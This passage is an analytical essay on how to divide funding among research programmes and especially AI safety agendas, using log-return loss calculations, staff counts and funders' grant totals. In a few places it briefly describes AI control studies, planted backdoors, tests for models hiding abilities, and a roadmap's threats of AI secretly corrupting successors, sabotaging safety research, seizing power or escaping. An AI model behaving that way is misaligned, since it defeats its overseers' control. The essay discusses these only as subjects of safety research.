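Bad estimates do harm only through the budget they lead to, and under logarithmic returns the harm is easy to calculate. Let pᵢ be programme i's correct share, sᵢ the share it actually gets, and B the whole budget. The correct shares are also the programmes' weights in the total value, which up to a constant scale is

Σ pᵢ ln(sᵢB) = ln B + Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ

As in Kelly's horse race, this is largest when every sᵢ equals pᵢ. Subtracting the value of the actual split from the value of the best one gives the loss:

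D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/sᵢ)

D is the relative entropy between the two splits. Multiplying the budget by e^D adds D to ln B, which exactly offsets the loss. A funder with the wrong split therefore needs e^D times as much money to do as well as one with the right split, and wastes a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of its budget.

If the funder splits the money 50/50 when 60/40 is right, the loss is

D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020

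which is like losing about 2% of the budget. If 90/10 is right, D is 0.368, and making up for an even split takes about 45% more money. Here are some other cases:

| Right split | Split used | Extra money needed | Share of budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50/50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 75/25 | 83/17 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 90/10 | 80/20 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 66.7% | 40.0% |

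Small errors do little harm because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In the earlier example, ignoring the optimiser's curse changes the split from 75/25 to 83/17, which wastes only about 2% of the budget. Finding out whether the right split is 50/50 or 60/40 is likewise worth no more than about 2% of the budget.

Overestimating the difference between programmes' chances of success costs a funder more than underestimating it. A funder who wrongly believes one programme is a strong favourite needs 67% more money to make up for the mistake, while one who wrongly treats a strong favourite as an equal needs 45% more. The formula exaggerates the danger of very small shares, because the logarithm falls without limit as funding approaches zero. Few programmes are so valuable that giving them nothing would be infinitely bad.

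### Funding by past results

A funder can also skip the forecasts and let results move the money. Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, propose this for subjects such as mathematics and theoretical physics, where they think nobody can honestly plan discoveries years ahead. In their simplest rule, a research group's share of the next budget equals its share of the output from the last one:

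next budget for group i = total budget × (output of group i) / (output of all groups)

A group that produced 60% of the output gets 60% of the money, regardless of its previous budget. Groups that produce more per euro therefore grow. As they grow, diminishing returns lower their output per euro, until every group produces the same amount per euro.

This equalises average returns, while the best division equalises marginal returns. The two divisions are the same if returns diminish at the same percentage rate in every group, and otherwise the rule can miss the best one. But Navascués and Budroni prove that a division with equal average returns always produces at least half of the maximum output if three conditions hold:

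- A group produces nothing without money, and more money never reduces its output.
- No group has increasing returns.
- The funder may cap a group's budget but does not guarantee anyone a minimum.

The simple rule settles at this division only if every group also starts with some money, returns diminish from the first euro, there are no caps, and each group's productivity stays constant.

Dividing a budget so that groups have equal average returns can lose nearly half the possible output. Suppose one group produces one unit of output from any sum, however small, and another produces one unit per million euros. With a million euros to divide, the best plan gives the first group a token amount and the second group the rest, for almost two units in total. Equalising average returns gives the whole million to the first group, for one unit.

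In practice the loss may be much smaller. Navascués and Budroni estimated return curves for six Austrian mathematicians and physicists who had shared €7.2 million equally. By their calculation, the equal split produced 184 papers, the rule would have produced 213, and the best division 225. They had only two data points for each person, and they call the number of papers a terrible measure of research.

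The rule works much worse if the funder also rewards groups for past grants. Suppose each group's next budget depends on its output multiplied by its last budget, and all groups have identical return curves. Whichever group starts with slightly more money gradually ends up with all of it. With 100 groups and output that grows with the square root of funding, total output falls to a tenth of what an equal split would produce.

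Funding by past results suits research that produces a steady flow of findings. But in Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, a programme produces no results until it succeeds, so this rule would cut its budget to zero after the first round. The rule would also never fund a new approach that had not been funded before. A funder could use it to divide money among groups within a programme, but would need another way to start new programmes and support those with a single distant goal.

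### How far is science funding from efficient?

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated how much a better division of research funding could achieve. They used a survey that asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. From such answers, they inferred how productive each professor expected to be. By this measure, a professor at the 90th percentile within a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th.

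More productive researchers already tended to have more money and time. Even so, the model implies that dividing the same resources differently could increase total scientific output by about 160%. Funding would have to rise by about 40% to achieve the same increase with the current division, partly because researchers would change how they use their time. That 40% is similar to the loss from splitting a budget evenly when a 90/10 split is right.

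Bertolotti and colleagues regard their estimates as plausible upper bounds, and the optimiser's curse is one reason to agree. The productivity figures come from what researchers believe about themselves and from hypothetical choices about salary. Moving money to the researchers with the highest figures would favour those who had overestimated themselves, so the gain would be smaller than predicted.

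## How are people and money divided among AI safety agendas?

There seems to be no full public record of how people and money are divided among AI safety agendas, and someone would need to know this to judge whether the division is good. The best sources are a yearly review that estimates how many people work on each agenda, and funders' announcements, which mostly give totals. Both mainly cover technical work, meaning research on AI systems themselves rather than on laws or company policy.

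Much of this work is on training methods. A company first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the repeated adjustment of a model's behaviour "iterative alignment".

Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Some use sparse coding to try to break the model's internal activity into pieces that each stand for one recognisable concept. Others try to reverse-engineer the steps of its computation.

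Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it hides its abilities during tests. In red-teaming, researchers attack a model to make it misbehave.

AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. In a typical study, one team plays the harmful model and another designs monitoring to catch it.

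Oversight researchers study how to check a model more capable than its supervisors. One approach is debate, in which models argue for different answers and researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend. Another is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

Theorists try to define agents and goals mathematically, or to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. Smaller groups design new kinds of AI meant to be safe from the start, or study how several AI systems behave together.

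### Counting people and papers

The most detailed count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts the field into about 70 agendas. The reviewers collected over 3,000 links, including every paper by about 120 safety researchers and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. A language model filtered the links, the reviewers went through the rest by hand, and about 800 made the final list. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and were not specialists in most of them, but they asked 50 researchers to check the parts those researchers knew best.

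On the project's *Methodology* page, the reviewers write that they don't collate public funding figures. Their estimates are therefore of people, in full-time equivalents, and usually take the form of a range. Adding up the entries for each family gives these totals:

| Family | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share of papers and posts | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, control and other work on behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% | 811 to 1,415 |
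| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% | 384 to 934 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 12 | 183 | 24% | 361 to 690 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% | 14 to 73 |
| Several AI systems or groups of people | 6 | 62 | 8% | 40 to 65 |
| Using AI to oversee or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% | 20 to 80 |
| New designs meant to be safe | 3 | 13 | 2% | 12 to 115 |

These totals are even rougher than the review's own estimates. They include "100+" as 100 and "over 500", the estimate for iterative alignment, as 500. Several agendas, including debate and one of the larger parts of theory, have no estimate. Some people and papers appear under more than one agenda.

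The ranges for single agendas can be very wide. An agenda's share is smallest if it has its lowest possible staff and every other agenda has its highest, and largest if the opposite is true. Here are the results for three agendas, one of which is chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers:

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Lowest share of staff | Highest share of staff | Share of papers and posts |
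|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 to 50 | 0.15% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10 to 100 | 0.3% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100 to 200 | 3.1% | 11.5% | 4.3% |

Control's highest possible share is about 20 times its lowest. Those extremes require the estimates for every other agenda to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, but even with all the others at the middle of their ranges, control could have anything from 0.2% to 2.0% of the staff. The figures show that more people reverse-engineer models than work on control, but not whether control or chain-of-thought monitoring has more people, so they are little help to a funder deciding which of those two is short of staff.

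Papers are easier to count than people, but an agenda's share of papers can differ widely from its share of staff. At least 100 people work on safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies run alongside their models, but the review has only six entries on them. Sparse coding has 44 entries from an estimated 50 to 100 people, and natural abstractions, a branch of theory, has ten entries from at most ten people. Theory as a whole has 8% of the papers and posts, but only 0.4% to 4.3% of the estimated staff.

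Counting papers would underestimate the agendas that companies favour and overestimate those popular with academics and independent researchers, because companies report much of their work in other ways. Arb Research notes that OpenAI now puts a large amount of its public safety work into the system cards it publishes with new models, each about 60 pages long.

The counts also don't measure how fast the field is growing. The review's list went from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but its authors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

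The review also estimates the share of staff on safety teams at five large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). The highest figure is under 5% and the lowest under 1%. These are upper limits, and it is hard to say who counts as safety staff at a company like Meta, which describes safety as part of its ordinary research. There is even less information about money. For Google DeepMind, the reviewers found only the whole company's 2024 spending of £1.3 billion, which leaves out most of the cost of its Gemini models.

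### What one funder asked for

Funders sometimes publish lists of the research they want. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It marked eight areas as favourites and set a higher bar for three others:

| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
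| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Seeing inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy did not say how it would split the $40 million among these groups, and its list of research areas is a poor guide to the split. Work on seeing inside models makes up a third of the areas on the list but only an eighth of its favourites.

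A place on the list is also weak evidence of promise. Open Philanthropy said that its choices were biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and that it was not trying to list the most important research. It set a higher bar for grants in some areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people), even though it thought it quite possible that no existing approach would be enough for such systems.

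Difficulty also affected Open Philanthropy's priorities. To test their defences, researchers plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) preferred work on spotting a trigger while the model is running. It also valued work on removing backdoors or identifying the trigger, but gave this lower priority because it is so hard.

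### What funders give

Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

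These totals are not broken down by agenda, but a few large grants can change the shares a lot. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. That is four times what it offered for all 21 areas in 2025. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. Redwood also does other work, but $35 million a year is a lot for an agenda that had at most 50 people in late 2025, so the review's staff estimates for control may already be badly out of date.

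The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the main philanthropic funders. Many are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. These are the amounts for AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
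| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |

If the guesses are right, these eight funders will give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's share will fall from about 74% to 56%. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million it reported, probably because the bulletin counts a wider range of grants. Longview's 2026 figure is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first.

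An agenda with many small projects could look well funded in a list of grants and still receive very little money. In 2025, Manifund, a platform through which individuals can make small grants quickly, made 234 grants and Coefficient Giving made 226, but Manifund gave less than 2% as much money.

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is one of the least certain figures. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, with health a major focus. Its AI resilience programme covers model safety, but also protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, so even an exact figure for the programme would not show how much goes to the research agendas in Arb Research's review.

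### The Alignment Project

Governments fund some of this research too. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities, and the fund had reached £27 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

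The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications led to 101 full proposals and 60 grants. The average grant was about £450,000. The funded researchers include economists studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop a system that forms and checks hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

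The Alignment Project says it chose research areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so its budget shares are meant to correct for how others divide their money. If it gave most of its money to theory, for example, that might mean only that other funders had neglected theory. The project also warned applicants not to judge a topic's importance by the length of its description, since it had written most about the topics its own teams and collaborators worked on.

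The UK government had planned a second round for summer 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who switched to one of the project's topics hoping for a second grant may now have to look for funding elsewhere.

### Gaps outside technical research

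All of these figures leave out a larger division, between technical research and everything else that might make AI safer. Michael Dickens looked at this for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in a report that reviews 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations. It names three neglected kinds of work:

- Persuading governments and companies to adopt safety measures, and drafting the laws. The report's summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites quick estimates that this gets less than 10% as much funding as research.
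- Non-technical work that would pay off even if AI transforms society within a few years. The summary says that much current work would be most useful if this took more than 15 years.
- Making sure that advanced AI is good for animals, which the summary says gets less than 5% of the resources for AI safety.

Dickens says he did not seriously try to estimate how money is split between research and policy, so his percentages are rough impressions. His firmest number is someone else's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. He also narrowed his search early to advocacy and animals, partly because people with more expertise were already looking for neglected technical research. The report is therefore a reason to look more closely at advocacy, but it can't show which technical agendas lack money.

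Dickens makes a case for animals that he calls extremely basic. He supposes that AI which does what people want would still have a 20% chance of being bad for animals, and points out that work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. This comparison has the same weakness as the proportional rule, because it leaves out how much harm the money could prevent.

### What sets the shares besides promise

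Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some agendas. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on iterative alignment. Most of them are in the teams that turn newly trained models into products. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers, so it would pay for much of this work even if it had no interest in long-term safety. Safeguards also protect a company's customers and reputation today. Proofs about idealised agents seem much less likely to help sell anything, and most theory agendas have ten people or fewer.

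But companies don't fully control what their researchers do. The review quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he can rarely get anyone to work on a particular thing, because researchers work on what they want to. As in Kitcher's models, some of the division is unplanned and results from many individual choices.

Computing costs can make an agenda's share of the money very different from its share of the people. Suppose two agendas each employ ten researchers at $300,000 a year, and one of them also needs $5 million of computing time. That agenda gets 73% of the money with half the people. Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to ask for larger computing budgets, and the Alignment Project offered more computing than academics can usually get. Extra computing mostly helps agendas that run experiments on large models, so their share of the money may rise even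 if nobody thinks they have become more likely to succeed.

The supply of trained people limits how quickly other agendas can grow. Arb Research counts three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, and one to five working on AI modelled on the human brain. It would be hard to spend $50 million on either next year, however promising it was. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and is paying for higher salaries to attract researchers. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute succeeds, theoretical researchers might be able to use much more money than they can now.

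Coefficient Giving says that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. A $20 million grant to an organisation the staff already know may therefore be easier to make than forty grants of $500,000 to people they don't know. If so, agendas with large, established organisations would receive more money for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

Work is also easier to fund and publish when its progress is easy to measure. A successful attack on a model is a clear result, and red-teaming has 57 entries in the review, more than any other agenda. The Alignment Project judged applications partly on whether they were feasible and actionable, which favours projects with obvious next steps. But Arb Research acknowledges that its review mostly captures problems people can already write papers about, so the gap between red-teaming and less measurable work is probably smaller than the difference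 in entries, by an unknown amount.

Finally, an agenda's share of research can lag behind opinion of it. In early 2025 so many people were already studying sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, that Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives. That year an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results with the method and gave it lower priority. Sparse coding still had 44 entries in the review, second only to red-teaming. Some of those papers must have been under way before the DeepMind results came out, and others may come from people who still think the method will work.

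## How should AI safety agendas be weighed against one another?

Commercial demand, staffing and computing costs explain much of how AI safety agendas get their budget shares, but researchers have argued for years, mostly in online posts, about whether those shares are right. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that because so little is known about the design or goals of future AI systems, different teams should work under different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions would turn out to be right. She also looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were exploring. This is a good case for funding several agendas, but it doesn't settle how much each one should get.

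### Matching work to the difficulty of alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want, and researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be for very capable systems. One proposal is to divide the work in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. For example, if there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy, and a 5% chance that it needs no special effort, then 75% of the work should go into methods meant for the hardest case.

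This proposal comes from someone who thinks alignment is very hard but doesn't want everyone to act on that belief. If a simple method would have been enough, it would be foolish for nobody to have worked on it because everyone thought it hopeless or unnecessary.

Used to set shares, this is the proportional rule again. Taken literally, it assigns 5% of researchers to the scenario in which alignment needs no special effort, so there would be no work for them to do.

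The levels of difficulty also overlap, because a method that handles the hardest case should work in an easier one too. Suppose researchers are 80% likely to finish a simple method in time and 10% likely to finish a demanding one. The simple method works only if alignment is easy, while the demanding one works either way. Raising the demanding method's chance by one percentage point is then worth

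0.75 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.79 points

since it helps in every hard world and in the easy worlds where the simple method isn't ready. Raising the simple method's chance by one point is worth 0.20 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.18 points. A point on the demanding method is therefore worth over four times as much. But if a team could add five points to the simple method in the time it takes to add one to the demanding method, it should still work on the simple one. The proposer accepts part of this, and expects that agendas for the worst case will probably take too long.

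The proposer also extends the rule to any property of a plan, such as the deadline it can meet. The rule can then give conflicting results for different properties. Suppose every method for hard worlds needs a decade of work, and there is a 50% chance of having that long. Applying the rule to difficulty would assign 75% of researchers to this slow work, but applying it to deadlines would assign only 50%.

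### Where one more team helps most

A funder can avoid these problems by multiplying the probability of each world by what one more team would achieve there. Here is an invented example in which a team has to choose one world to prepare for:

| World | Probability | Cut in the chance of failure in that world | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| Middling | 35% | 1 point | 0.35 points |
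| Hard | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.075 points |

The team should prepare for the world of medium difficulty, even though the easy world is more likely. In the easy world, things would probably go well without the team, and in the hard world, most of what it tries would fail.

The answer depends only a little on the probabilities and much more on the guesses about what a team can do. Someone who put 80% on the easy world, 15% on the middling one and 5% on the hard one would get gains of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.025 points, and would still send the team to work on the middling world. But if a team could cut the chance of failure in the easy world by a full point instead of a tenth, the easy world would come first.

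The gains in the table apply only to the next team. If each world currently has the same number of teams and returns are logarithmic, the best shares are proportional to the gains, with about 74% of the teams in the middling world, 16% in the hard world and just over 10% in the easy world. Dividing the teams 50/35/15 to match the probabilities would waste about a third of the budget.

### Greenblatt's five plans

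Scenarios can also differ in how hard people try to prevent a disaster. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort, including a plan E that the title leaves out:

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
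| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | A limited amount of computing |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under plan A, about 45% under plan D and 75% under plan E. He concludes that people should concentrate on plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

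Some invented probabilities show why the middle plans can matter most. If plan A has a 5% chance of happening, removing its entire 7% risk would lower the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points. If plan D has a 40% chance, its 45% risk contributes 18 points, so research could reduce the overall risk far more. Plan E might contribute 11 points if it has a 15% chance, but almost nobody would use the research in that world.

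The plans also suit different agendas. Ten years might be enough for theorists to develop a new method and for others to test it, but a few months would leave time only for methods that already work or that AI systems could develop quickly.

The framework can include work to change political will, although one critic complains that it treats political will as fixed. By these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from plan D to plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. If plan D has a 40% chance of happening, technical researchers would have to cut the risk within it by 0.95 points for the same reduction.

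The comparison is sensitive to how safe plan A is. In estimates made for a 2026 scenario, plan A's risk rises to about 19%, while plan D's stays at about 45%. With these figures, the same political change would lower the overall risk by 0.26 percentage points, about a third less than with the earlier ones.

### Diversifying like an investor

Another argument for spreading effort comes from finance. Its supporters say that an individual may sensibly bet on the research with the highest expected value, but that a whole field shouldn't bet only on that research, because the field would fail if the research did. They recommend a few big bets and many small ones.

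An interpretability researcher replied that investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a lower expected return in exchange. In AI safety the aim is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so there is no reason to sacrifice expected return to reduce variance.

The mathematics supports this reply. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a catastrophe with probability p or none. If they count as one and zero, the variance is

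p(1 − p)

If catastrophe either happens or doesn't, the variance of the outcome depends only on the probability of catastrophe. An investor can choose between two funds with the same average return and different variances, but two research portfolios that leave the same chance of catastrophe also have the same variance, so a funder has no separate choice to make about variance.

But spreading effort can lower p itself, because a second agenda may work where the first fails. Even a funder who cares only about expected value then has a reason to fund both. The investors' rule therefore gives roughly the right advice, though risk aversion is the wrong reason for it.

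The reason matters when returns increase. The critic expected each agenda's returns to increase at first, because doing research alone in a field is hard, and to diminish later. He also thought alignment work might reduce risk only once it is fully mature. Agendas would then need a critical mass, as some of Kitcher's methods do, and a field with too few teams for two agendas should concentrate on one.

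Even then, it may be worth starting with both. Suppose each agenda has an independent 50% chance of being workable, and a year's work by five teams would show whether it is. Choosing one at random gives a 50% chance of backing a workable agenda. Testing both first raises that chance to 75%, provided enough time remains for the chosen agenda to mature. The critic agreed that the value of information probably favours a diverse portfolio, though he didn't think this was obvious.

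Supporters of diversification also point to the field's history. AI safety researchers long put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and encouraged others to do the same. Few of them worked on other kinds of deep learning, which most of the wider field was studying and later looked at least as promising. In hindsight, some of those researchers should probably have switched earlier. Their mistake is a reason to be suspicious when most of a small field agrees on what to study, though one case can't show how much diversity is best.

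### Two ratios for alignment and control

Researchers have also disagreed publicly about how many people should work on alignment and how many on AI control. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* recommends moving people between the two areas until adding one more person to either would reduce the chance of disaster by the same amount. Its author guessed that this would divide the post's readers nearly evenly between the two areas.

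Another researcher later proposed about eight alignment researchers for each control researcher. He estimated the existing ratio at about four to one. He thought control work was about a quarter as valuable as alignment work, but doubled its value because fewer people were doing it. On these figures, the next alignment researcher adds twice as much value as the next control researcher.

Getting from there to eight to one requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic (η = 1), doubling the ratio halves alignment's advantage in marginal value and makes the two equal at the margin, so eight to one is right. If η is 0.5, marginal value falls more slowly and the best ratio is 16 to one. If η is 2, it falls faster and the best ratio is less than six to one.

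Both researchers would move people until the marginal values are equal, so they disagree about the inputs, not the rule. Under logarithmic returns, it is possible to work out what each would lose if the other were right:

| Alignment researchers per control researcher | Budget wasted if 1 is right | Budget wasted if 8 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 29% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 37% | 0% |

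Moving from four alignment researchers per control researcher to eight would save only about 3% of the budget, even if eight is exactly right. The person who proposed eight said that being off by a factor of two wasn't a serious problem. Of two people who replied with lower ratios, one preferred three or four to one, and the other two or three to one. A funder who thinks ratios of one and eight are equally likely to be right should average the shares they give alignment, 50% and 89%. That puts 69% of the researchers on alignment, or a little over two for each control researcher.

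The two ratios also describe different groups. An even split among the readers of one post is little evidence of what AI companies should do, while the eight-to-one proposal was meant to include the companies' own safety staff. Suppose companies employ half of all alignment and control researchers, with 16 in alignment for each one in control. The rest of the field then needs a ratio of only about five to one for the total to reach eight to one, and a funder who applied the overall ratio to its own grants would give control too little.

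### What one more researcher adds

Some people have tried to estimate how much a single researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe. One estimate assumed a 10% chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each gets credit for 0.01 percentage points.

A commenter objected that this is an average, and that the next researcher would add less than the average. With 500 people, the field's chance of averting a disaster would be much more than half of its chance with 1,000. The commenter suggested estimating how much each doubling of the field's total past effort reduces the remaining risk, and tried figures of 5% to 10%.

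Suppose the risk is 20%, the field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work, and each doubling of that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Another 5,000 researcher-years would lower the risk to 18%, and the first of them would lower it by about six in a million. Once the field had done 20,000 researcher-years, one more would lower the risk by just over one in a million. If each doubling removed only 5% of the remaining risk, the first researcher-year after the initial 5,000 would lower it by about three in a million.

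These numbers are too rough to base a career decision on by themselves, but the method is useful for comparing agendas. Suppose doubling an agenda with 200 people would cut the risk by one point, and doubling an agenda with 20 people would cut it by half a point. Doubling the smaller agenda reduces the risk half as much but takes a tenth as many people, so each person who joins it reduces the risk about five times as much.

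A smooth curve can mislead when a few people or groups do most of the important work. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve, since a large organisation might achieve something that no number of separate researchers could. People entering the field don't yet know how good they will be, so they should expect to contribute about as much as the average researcher. If a few exceptional people raise that average, it is more than the typical researcher contributes.

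### What leaders in the field would fund next

In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) surveyed attendees beforehand and published answers from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

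The organisers asked respondents to rate whether several areas should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Efforts to make the long-term future better, beyond avoiding disaster, averaged +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

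That last average combines opposing views. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

When the respondents could choose up to three of 14 kinds of work to receive significantly more money, only 15% picked technical AI safety, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy were picked most often. This doesn't mean they wanted technical research to have 15% of the budget, or even a smaller share than advocacy. Someone who thinks technical research deserves most of the money could still choose advocacy for the next grant if technical research already has most of what it needs.

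The survey is weak evidence about where money would do the most good. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views and recommended reading that argued for more work on human takeovers. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably already thought about the question, and that some had answered before reading anything.

The critic also thought people had read the question differently. Some may have wanted nearly every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed total and so had to cut something. An answer of −1 from the second group might just mean that they thought other areas needed the money more. A survey that asked people to divide a stated sum would have avoided this ambiguity.

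### Short deadlines

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed, as a heuristic, matching resources to each project's chance of being the best. That chance can depend heavily on how much time is left, and some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research very soon. Rodriguez and Cox report from an interview with Kokotajlo that his median estimate for this is the end of 2028.

Suppose a quick agenda would be ready within a year and cut the risk by one point, while a slow one would take six years and cut it by four points. If there is a 25% chance of having six years, each agenda is worth one point in expectation. If an international agreement raised that chance to 40%, the slow agenda would be worth 1.6 points and should get more funding, even though nobody had learned anything new about the research.

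The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes in detail a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so a funder shouldn't plan as if the extra ten years were likely.

The project's roadmap for alignment work mostly assumes the less hopeful plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. It warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. The roadmap has four phases:

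- **Preparation** lasts until AI systems roughly triple the effective labour going into AI research.
- **Mitigation** covers the period when AI systems may be secretly working against the company, but can also speed up safety research a great deal.
- **A pause** follows, in which the company stops making its systems more capable and uses most of its lead for safety work.
- **Handoff** comes when the company lets AI systems manage the development of their successors.

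The roadmap ranks four threats for the period before handoff. From most to least serious, they are AI systems secretly corrupting future models, sabotaging safety research, gaining political power, and escaping from the company's computers. The roadmap doesn't assign a budget share to any of them, and the ranking alone can't determine one, because a company might need a much larger team for a lesser threat than for the worst one.

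### Computing as part of the research budget

The roadmap relies on AI systems to do much of the safety research. A company would then choose how much computing and how many people to give each agenda. In papers for the 2026 meeting, some people treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

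Automation will probably help some agendas more than others. AI systems can test thousands of variations when an experiment has a clear score, but people may struggle to judge their answers to a conceptual question. It may seem obvious that the easily automated agenda should then get more money, but this depends on how quickly returns diminish. Take two otherwise identical agendas, and suppose automation makes each dollar ten times as productive in one of them:

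| η | Share for the automated agenda |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |

With logarithmic returns, making every dollar in an agenda ten times as productive doesn't change the split. It adds the same amount to the agenda's value whatever its budget, just as a higher payout didn't change the stakes of Kelly's gambler. When returns diminish faster, a small budget covers most of what the automated agenda needs, and the money does more good in the other agenda.

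People also have to check the results. Suppose AI systems produce 200 results a week in an agenda whose staff can check only 20. More computing would then add nothing, and the next dollar should go toward hiring another person or finding a better way to check. Similarly, according to the roadmap, more capable systems wouldn't speed up the research beyond a certain point, because they would have to wait for people to understand what they had done.

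Automation also changes the best time to spend. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, which it can use for a single pause. If its AI systems make safety research twice as fast, the pause produces as much research as an ordinary year. If the company waits until they make research ten times as fast, the same pause produces five years' worth. But more capable systems are also more dangerous, and a company that waits too long may lose control of them before the pause begins.

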